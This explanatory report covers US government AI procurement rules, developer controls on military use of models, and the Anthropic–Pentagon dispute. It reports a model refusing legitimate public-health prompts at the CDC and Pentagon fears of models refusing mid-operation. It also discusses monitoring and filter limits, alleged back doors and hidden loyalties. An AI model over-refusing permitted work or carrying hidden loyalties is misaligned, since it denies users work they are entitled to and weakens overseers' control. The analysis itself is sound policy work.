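After companies objected, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. The new licence is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Under that licence, an agency that bought a model to summarise public comments could not use it for investigations, even lawful ones.

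GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when a language model is an important feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. GSA calls the clause a class deviation from its regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment.

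The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms, according to Mondaq. A developer that cares about a particular ban would therefore do better to negotiate it into the contract than to rely on its usage policy. The government can stop using a model at any time. GSA evidently wants some safeguards to stay in place, because a supplier must report any change that seriously weakens them within seven days.

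### "Unbiased AI"

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, concerns the political slant of a model's answers. On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies how to carry out the order. The Department of Energy (2026) summarises the order's two principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), agencies had to put terms reflecting these principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, amend existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

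The Pentagon issued its own contract templates in October 2026. Under the templates, a model should put factual accuracy first, admit uncertainty and not manipulate its answers to favour an ideology. If officials send written notice of an answer that seems to break the rules, the contractor has 15 business days to respond. The Pentagon intends compliance to be a material term of the contract, which gives it grounds to act against a supplier that won't correct a violation. MeriTalk reports that John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, called compliance with the order and the budget office's memorandum mandatory, but that individual offices can adapt the wording to the risk and complexity of a purchase.

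Officials may also ask how the company trained, tested and safeguarded the model, and the answers could help the military judge whether it is reliable. Neutrality is much harder to judge, because two officials may disagree about whether an answer on immigration or climate policy is slanted. A supplier that wants to keep its contract has a reason to satisfy the one who complains. Hegseth's January memorandum called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for purchases, although *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that he left the term undefined.

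GSA's final clause mostly drops the "unbiased AI principles" and requires only "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, although the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

The budget office's memorandum also exempts models on national security systems, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The neutrality rules may therefore apply to a chatbot that fills in travel forms on GenAI.mil but not to a model that helps choose targets on a classified network. Hegseth's memorandum has no such exemption and bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" throughout the department.

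## What can a developer do to limit how a government uses its model?

A developer can write rules for a government customer, train the model to refuse some requests, or keep control of the servers. How well these measures work depends on where the model runs. Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from Pentagon work produced evidence about what the company could see and do once the military had the model. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on US classified networks.

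### Usage policies and contract clauses

A developer can forbid certain uses in its usage policy. If an officer proposes one of them, a military lawyer can point to the policy, and the officer may drop the idea. Anthropic can suspend a commercial customer that breaks its policy, but on the Pentagon's systems the policy is "a purely contractual limit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy there and cannot see directly how the military uses Claude. The policy still applies on a network cut off from the internet, but a breach is harder to discover.

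The developer can also relax its own policy. When Anthropic decides whether to make an exception for a government body, it considers how well its models suit the work, what the law lets the agency do, what safeguards are in place, how independent and democratic the oversight is, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to the company. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as the foreign intelligence analysis covered by the published exception. The published policy was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's largest military customer could do.

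A ban written into a negotiated contract is more secure, because neither side can normally change it alone. OpenAI says its Pentagon contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so that the contract's limits would still apply if the government later relaxed those rules. OpenAI could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

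The main published limits differ in scope. The date for Anthropic's general policy comes from *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company terms.

| Terms and date | Surveillance | Weapons | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general usage policy, in effect from 12 November 2026 | No tracking of people's movements, communications or associations without consent | No weapons design, targeting or fire control | Anthropic can tailor the limits for governments by contract |
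| Anthropic, exceptions for selected government bodies, 16 March 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed; domestic surveillance barred | No design or use of weapons | Bans on censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stay |
| Anthropic, Pentagon policy as of January 2026, as the court describes it | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | Offensive cyber operations allowed |
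| OpenAI, Pentagon agreement, 28 February 2026, with additions published on 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | No high-stakes decisions that require human approval |
| OpenAI, national security principles, 8 July 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance | No directing of autonomous weapons | No high-stakes automated decisions |

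OpenAI's July principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appear stricter on weapons than the February contract. The principles rule out directing autonomous weapons altogether, while the contract rules it out only where another rule already requires human control.

The terms for classified work at Google and xAI (now merged with SpaceX) are harder to determine. The Pentagon summarises them as "lawful operational use", and The Intercept had not obtained the agreements. Meta was not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement. It has released open-weight models under a download licence that sets usage rules, but it cannot see whether a government follows them.

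A contract also needs a way to handle emergencies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. This would let a developer approve a defensible use that nobody had foreseen, but it could leave an officer waiting for a company's answer during an operation. Michael described the proposal as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage restrictions. The two sides could avoid the call by writing exceptions into the contract in advance, but only for emergencies they can predict.

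### Refusals that travel with the model

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they can stop an answer even on a disconnected network with no one at the developer watching. Anyone who holds the weights, including the developer, can weaken the refusals by further training, but a customer using a hosted copy cannot.

A model cannot check who is asking, so it may refuse people who have good reason to ask. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Presumably a question about a dangerous pathogen is routine at the CDC but more worrying from an anonymous account. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to adapt the model's use to the CDC's mission. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were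 malicious or even negligent. She did not specify whether training or a separate filter had caused the refusals.

The government later used refusals as evidence that Claude might fail in combat. The law firm Steptoe's summary of the second court ruling, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), mentions that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation, and the appeals court found that concern reasonable.

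The CDC episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov because the agency was not using it. Anthropic also told the California court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. But the Pentagon's worry would apply to any model trained to refuse some requests. An officer can ask a superior to overrule a cautious lawyer, but if a model refuses, the officer has to find another model or do the work by hand.

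### Filters and the servers they run on

A filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard, a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so the monitor is useful only if someone on the government's side reads them.

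OpenAI says it took the opposite approach and kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other controls on its Pentagon deployment. In a February statement, it complained that other laboratories had removed guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov partly supports this complaint. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Neither company is a neutral judge of a competitor, but Anthropic's account of its own system is better supported. The Pentagon had the chance to contest that account in court and did not, while OpenAI is the only source for its account of its classifiers.

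Whoever runs the server can switch a filter off, so a developer that wants dependable filters has to host the model itself or trust the company that does. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon. This argument is good for a drone that loses its connection, but less convincing for a system in which a model on a distant server picks the targets and simpler software on the drone does the rest. OpenAI would have to rely on its classifiers and its contract to prevent that.

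On classified networks, hosting is a less useful check because the developer may have no part in running the computers. Anthropic's role in deploying Claude on Pentagon systems ended when it handed the model to the department or a main contractor. A developer can still install a filter that works without the internet, but it will get no alerts and will need someone inside to adjust the filter.

### People inside and records of use

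A developer could have employees with security clearances watch for misuse. OpenAI has promised to provide engineers who work alongside government users and to keep safety researchers "in the loop". These employees can work on a network with no outside connection, and they may understand a project well enough to notice misuse that a filter would miss. OpenAI's statement does not specify how many there will be or whether they can stop a use they object to.

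The government has a good deal of control over a developer's cleared staff. It decides who gets a clearance (Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months of vetting) and which projects they may see. Secrecy rules also restrict what they can tell uncleared colleagues, possibly including the executives who would have to decide whether to end a contract.

A developer with no staff inside the government can ask its contractors how its model is being used, but Anthropic's experience suggests that even asking can be held against it. An Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Michael told the court that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. It is unclear whether the concern was legal, moral or about whether Claude could do the job, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael still listed the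 episode among his reasons for calling the company a security risk, which gives other suppliers a reason to ask fewer questions.

Logs may deter an official who expects an auditor to read them, though they cannot stop a request. They work without an internet connection. But whoever operates the system holds the logs, and on a classified network that is normally the government or its contractor.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, think the government should hold the records of how a model is used. They worry that a supplier's hidden rules could suppress or alter an answer and leave the military unable to work out why. They want the state to record each prompt, the model version, the rules that were triggered and what the humans did next, and to control the refusal rules. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, and it is meant to protect the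 state from its supplier. An inspector general or a court could use the same records to check on the state if they had a right to see them, but a developer would have to negotiate that right for itself.

### Withholding the next version

A developer can also refuse to supply new models. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the cloud company and the Pentagon then test it before approving it for use. Anthropic can decline to hand over the replacement, even for a disconnected network, but the old model keeps running.

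Wei and Shu count a developer's threat to withdraw its model as a source of power over a military that has built its work around that model, and for a short time it can be. Olson (2026) notes in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude only hours before Central Command reportedly used it in the strikes on Iran. By her account, Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months.

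MeriTalk reports that in June 2026 Michael described the transition as about two-thirds complete, with OpenAI's and Google's models moving onto classified networks and causing little disruption. He had a strong incentive to play down any disruption. But a military that can switch suppliers in well under a year has little to fear if one of them withdraws. A refusal to supply would matter far more if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits.

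Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic did not threaten to cut the Pentagon off suddenly.

### No back door, and no view

In a Pentagon memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might take the more drastic step of disabling Claude or changing its behaviour during a military operation. He also raised the possibility of back doors, which would give Anthropic secret access to a system it had already delivered.

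Judge Lin concluded in August that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". It cannot reach, alter or shut down a deployed model, and it cannot read the military's prompts. A deployed model also does not drift by itself, because its weights stay fixed. The evidence for this came from Anthropic, so it is weaker than an independent inspection. But the government offered nothing to rebut it, never described how a back door would work, and had backed away from the theory by the time of the ruling.

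The finding is about access after delivery, so it does not exclude behaviour that a developer trains into a model beforehand, such as the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about. The Pentagon guards against these by testing models before approving them. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests, and the Pentagon's record contains no explanation of why they would be inadequate. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which is more reassuring about Anthropic than about frontier models in general.

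Anthropic was cleared of being able to sabotage Claude because it lacks access to the model when the government uses it. For the same reason, it cannot monitor or enforce its own red lines, and Amodei could not tell Bloomberg in June whether Claude had played a part in the missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the CEO was nonetheless confident that the use had not broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. Since he didn't know the facts, he had to assume that a human really had decided. Anthropic's red line rules out weapons that act without a human, but it still allows the military to use Claude to suggest targets.

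The Next Web also reports that the Pentagon used a platform that runs Claude to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The figure does not show that anyone rushed an approval, because many officers may have been working at once and some targets may have been chosen long before. But a red line about human control depends heavily on whether each officer considered a target properly or just clicked through a list, and Anthropic had no way to check.

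### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an office in the Pentagon wants a daily profile of everyone organising a protest in several American cities. The organisers are all American, and nobody suspects them of a crime. The office has public posts, purchased location data and police reports. Each morning an analyst asks a model on a classified network to combine them into an account of each organiser's contacts, movements and plans.

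The office's lawyers could stop the project before it starts, but only if somebody asks them and takes their advice. They should stop it under OpenAI's agreement, which prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons and specifically mentions purchased data. If the office belonged to an intelligence agency such as the NSA, it would need a separate agreement to use the model at all. Anthropic's general policy and its published exceptions would forbid the profiles too. The policy it had with the Pentagon is less clear, because it prohibited *mass* surveillance of Americans, and a government lawyer might argue that profiling 60 organisers is not mass surveillance.

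The analyst probably reaches the model through a contractor's software. The contractor could refuse to build a profiling tool, or could restrict who may use it. Anthropic's platform partners had agreed to its usage policy, so they would have grounds to object, but they depend on the Pentagon for business.

The model itself might refuse to write the profiles, but the office could then turn to another supplier's model or have the analyst write them. If the model complied, the project would then breach the contract under OpenAI's terms, and arguably under Anthropic's, and only a filter could still stop it.

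What happens next depends on the supplier. Claude Gov's monitor would record a risk score, perhaps a high one, but the analyst would still receive the profile. If OpenAI's system works as the company describes, a classifier could block the answer or alert a cleared employee. The classifier would have to distinguish a profile of an American protester from one of a foreign agent. The two might look very similar, although a name, a city and a police report would help tell them apart.

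Someone reading the logs could detect what the office is doing more easily from its daily routine than from any single request, because the same users would be asking about the same people every morning. A cleared OpenAI engineer or a government auditor might notice this pattern. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, so it would learn about the profiles only if an official, a contractor or a journalist revealed them.

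Even then, it could do little about the copy already in use. It could object, end its contract and refuse to supply the next model, but the old one would keep producing profiles until the government removed it. OpenAI says it controls the deployment, so it could in principle suspend the service. But if the office kept its project secret and the filters missed it, neither the two developers nor the organisers would know about it.

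## What does "any lawful use" allow?

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the term "any lawful use" into Pentagon contracts. A developer that agrees to it gives up its own bans and relies on US law to prevent harmful uses. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. US law restricts both to some extent, but it does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and it lets agencies learn a great deal about Americans without a judge's approval.

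### Autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't explain what level is appropriate, as the Arms Control Association noted when the Pentagon reissued the policy. It also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hour and the kind of target, then let the weapon select individual targets. Michael Horowitz, who presented the 2023 revision for the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

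Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A missile that steers itself towards a tank formation its operator chose is semi-autonomous. A drone sent out to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because nobody has picked out the individual tanks. Software that suggests targets to an officer, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran campaign, counts as semi-autonomous, or falls outside the directive if it isn't part of a weapon. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so a developer that uses the term in a contract would be wise to define it.

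Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, that the testing is realistic, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Emil Michael, who argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is now one of the three officials at the development stage.

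Many systems are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles. The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, which may be the most important gap for frontier models, because these models are already useful for hacking but too large to run on most drones. The directive binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not apply to the CIA, police forces or border agencies.

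The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Within 30 days of granting a waiver, the Pentagon must tell Congress the reason, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. This reporting duty also applies to any directive that replaces the current one, but if a replacement dropped the review, there would be no waivers to report.

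In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which it must then review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Trump wants the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but his instruction doesn't mention human judgment.

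The military is already planning for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says faster wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official was describing current practice, which a contract for any lawful use would not require the Pentagon to maintain.

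Breaking the directive might not even breach such a contract. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so a government lawyer could argue that a use can violate it and still be lawful.

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the directive permits. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules have no special provisions for weapons that choose their own targets. A drone that can't tell a tank from a bus would be unlawful to use in a town but might be lawful in an empty desert. The directive requires a legal review before the military acquires or modifies such a weapon, but the Pentagon's own lawyers conduct it, and American courts have generally declined to review targeting decisions.

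### Surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to enter a home or read private messages. A judge grants one if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Police don't need a warrant to watch someone in the street or read a public post. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people generally lose this protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank or phone company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about a robbery suspect whose phone company had given the police months of location records. Police now normally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of location records, because these records reveal so much about a person's life.

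The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs much of the spying that agencies do inside the United States. To wiretap someone there for foreign intelligence, the government usually has to convince a special court, which meets in secret, that the target is probably working for a foreign power. Section 702 of the act, however, lets agencies collect without a warrant the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI can then search those communications for information about a particular American.

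Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* explains that collection continues because the FISA court had already authorised it until March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter item *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A contract for "any lawful use" could therefore cover analysis of messages collected under an authority that Congress has let lapse.

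Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most American spying abroad. FISA doesn't cover this spying, and no judge approves it. Agencies can keep some of the information they pick up about Americans if they follow procedures approved by the attorney general. A president can amend the order without Congress.

Apart from the rules for searching Section 702 data, these laws regulate how an agency gets information much more than how it uses information it already has. That difference mattered less when analysis required many people.

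### An example: naming the owners of 50,000 phones

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a month of location records for 50,000 phones in an American city from a data broker, which collected them from weather apps and games. Each record has an advertising ID, a time and a place, but no name.

The agency probably doesn't need a warrant to buy the data. A federal statute limits what phone companies can give the government, but it generally doesn't cover brokers that got their data from apps. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden's office, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that *Carpenter* does not require a warrant for data it buys. Executive Order 12333 still requires the agency to have a legitimate intelligence purpose and follow the attorney general's procedures. Under the Pentagon's version of those procedures, data that anyone can buy counts as publicly available.

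Next, the agency asks a model to identify the phones' owners. A phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one dental practice probably belongs to a dentist or receptionist who lives in that house. The model checks property records, staff pages and social media, then writes a name and a confidence score. An analyst who spent half an hour on each phone would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Many copies of a model working in parallel might finish in days. The agency has taken nothing new from the phones' owners, so under the traditional view it has not conducted another search and needs no warrant.

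Government agents can follow a dentist down the street without a judge's approval, but the government needs that approval to read her messages, search her house or make her phone company supply several more weeks of her location records. In a foreign intelligence investigation, that would usually mean an order from the FISA court.

Courts might eventually disagree with the agency about the purchase. The records reveal the same things as those in *Carpenter*, and it would be strange if the government could buy what the Constitution stops it from demanding. But the broker sells willingly, a hedge fund could buy the same file, and the phones' owners tapped "allow". The Supreme Court also called its *Carpenter* ruling narrow, and the case did not involve a purchase.

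The naming step is also unsettled. A judge could decide that assembling a month of someone's life from scattered records is itself a search, even if collecting each record was not. The FISA court came close to this idea in March 2026, when it found that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages amounted to a search of that person, according to a New York Times report cited by IBTimes UK. The ruling concerns Section 702 data, so it doesn't govern purchased records, but its reasoning would fit them well.

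Courts may not get to decide soon, because the dentist can't sue over a file she doesn't know about, and she may never find out about it unless prosecutors use it against her. She would have a better case if the agency had picked the phones because they were at a protest. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records about how people exercise their First Amendment rights, though it has exceptions for law enforcement.

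US law has no general definition of "mass surveillance". An official could honestly promise that the agency obeys all surveillance law while it runs this project. Deliberately tracking the dentist would breach a contract with OpenAI's published terms, but probably not one whose only limit was "any lawful use".

### What is left of the rules specific to AI

Until June 2026, national security agencies also had a list of things they could not do with AI. The governance framework issued with President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 set out the prohibited uses, which included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason, and taking humans out of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Some items only repeated existing law, but others went beyond it.

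NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which on its plain meaning includes the framework and its list. The list had lasted less than 20 months. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and claims that it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The list would have been only a modest obstacle to the phone project, because the word "solely" let an agency track protesters if it also had another reason, but an agency lawyer could still have cited it.

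These are the main public limits that still apply:

| Rule | What it requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Designs that allow human judgment; testing; senior review of some autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |
| The Pentagon's AI ethical principles of 2020, which the directive applies to weapons | AI that staff understand, have tested and can switch off | The Pentagon |
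| Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act | Notice to Congress within 30 days of a waiver | Congress |
| NSPM-11 | No AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" | The president |

The surveillance ban in NSPM-11 adds little because it covers only surveillance that was already illegal. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, but it creates no right that a citizen could enforce in court. It also called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September, along with a classified annex, so some of the current limits may be secret.

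The privacy group EPIC thinks the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). Klare sees it and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration (*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Klare has a point about reliability, because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. But EPIC's reading fits the text better on surveillance.

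### Who should draw the line?

Hegseth holds that Anthropic must allow any use the Pentagon deems lawful, according to the Associated Press in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The principle behind this is respectable. Voters choose the president and Congress, who make the rules for soldiers and spies, and a company that finds those rules too loose can campaign for stricter ones like anyone else.

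The Pentagon's argument that the law should decide works best for rules that Congress made. Congress wrote FISA, debated Section 702 in public and let it lapse. Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects any renewal next year to be "very different", according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*. But the law in question is often a rule that the executive branch made and can rewrite. Pentagon officials wrote Directive 3000.09, and presidents wrote Executive Order 12333 and NSPM-11. On autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed.

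Critics also object to the word "deems", because the executive interprets the law for itself, often in secret. The March ruling is good evidence for their concern. Analysts had been using filters to pull one American's messages out of a larger set of results. The agencies did not treat this as a search, so they skipped the sign-off, written justification and records that the law has required since 2024. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but had published neither by late October. Meanwhile, the FBI reported that almost 99 percent of its searches followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that agencies didn't log the filtered searches as queries, so the audits missed them. A compliance rate based on logged searches therefore doesn't cover them.

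No AI company could have caught the problem, but a judge did because the court reviews the Section 702 programme every year. No court routinely reviews purchased data or autonomous weapons in the same way, so a similar mistake there could last much longer.

The complaint that the law is out of date is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. More than two dozen civil liberties groups wrote to congressional leaders in November that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data. In the phone example, the old rules protected the dentist partly because nobody had 12 years to spend identifying her and her neighbours. Courts can adapt the law, as *Carpenter* showed, but only when a case reaches them. The law of armed conflict is weakly enforced, but it is less outdated despite being older, because it judges an attack by the harm the attacker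 expects, not by how much work the attack takes.

The Pentagon's defenders can reply that even an imperfect law is better than a private veto, because a supplier has no democratic mandate. That is true, and a supplier will often misjudge an operation it can't see. But a supplier's limits can only narrow what the law allows, because a company cannot authorise what the law forbids.

A company's lack of a mandate matters more for some refusals than for others. If a developer wrongly refuses to help an agency identify phone users, the agency loses some time, whereas soldiers could die if a developer wrongly blocks a system their unit needs under fire. Company restrictions therefore seem easier to defend on domestic surveillance, where the law also sets fewer limits, than on weapons.

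NSPM-11 addresses the battlefield worry by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system the military depends on. That would stop a supplier from cutting off a unit in combat, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a contract that lists forbidden uses in advance. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum more broadly, as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the text covers only companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. None of those policies mentions usage terms, although an official could stretch "prevent use of" to cover them.

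## How did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out, and what terms did its rivals accept?

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal site for commercial AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), both bans had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, apparently without objection from the department.

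### From draft clauses to an ultimatum

Amodei and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael began exchanging emails and draft contract language on 4 December. On 9 January, while they were still negotiating, Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against department policy. Six days later, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits he wanted. He wrote that the limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon on military operations.

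Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published his essay on the dangers of AI in democracies in January and gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Michael complained that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. The talks seem to have been calmer. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, told the court that they stayed cordial, and Michael did not dispute this.

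In February the dispute widened to include the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. A senior administration official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive about it in a way that implied disapproval, because people were shot during the raid. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Both accounts could be roughly true if a technical question sounded like an objection, but neither shows what Claude did in the raid.

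On 24 February, Amodei and Heck met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the Pentagon did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said he had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

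If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from its contractors' defence work. The government had never applied the label to an American company. Alternatively, he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept defence orders.

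### What each side was defending

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

On weapons, his main argument was that today's frontier models were too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved, and he saw no oversight that could replace the judgment of trained soldiers. He still called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The reliability argument is Anthropic's best, because a developer has usually seen its model fail in ways a customer has not, and few people would blame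 a manufacturer for refusing to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can turn the records that agencies buy without a warrant into a detailed picture of anyone's life. According to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so that an analyst who meant to obey the law could break it.

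The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military used Claude. That evening Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He argued that at some point people had to trust the military "to do the right thing". The senior official who spoke to Axios argued more practically that the two categories had a large grey area, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block something.

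For example, a ship's defences may have to shoot down 30 drones faster than a person can approve each shot, and an agency reading a foreign spy's messages will also read those of the Americans he writes to. An officer needs to know beforehand whether the supplier would object. If the Pentagon used models from several suppliers in one system, and each supplier defined an autonomous weapon differently, commanders would have to follow all the definitions at once.

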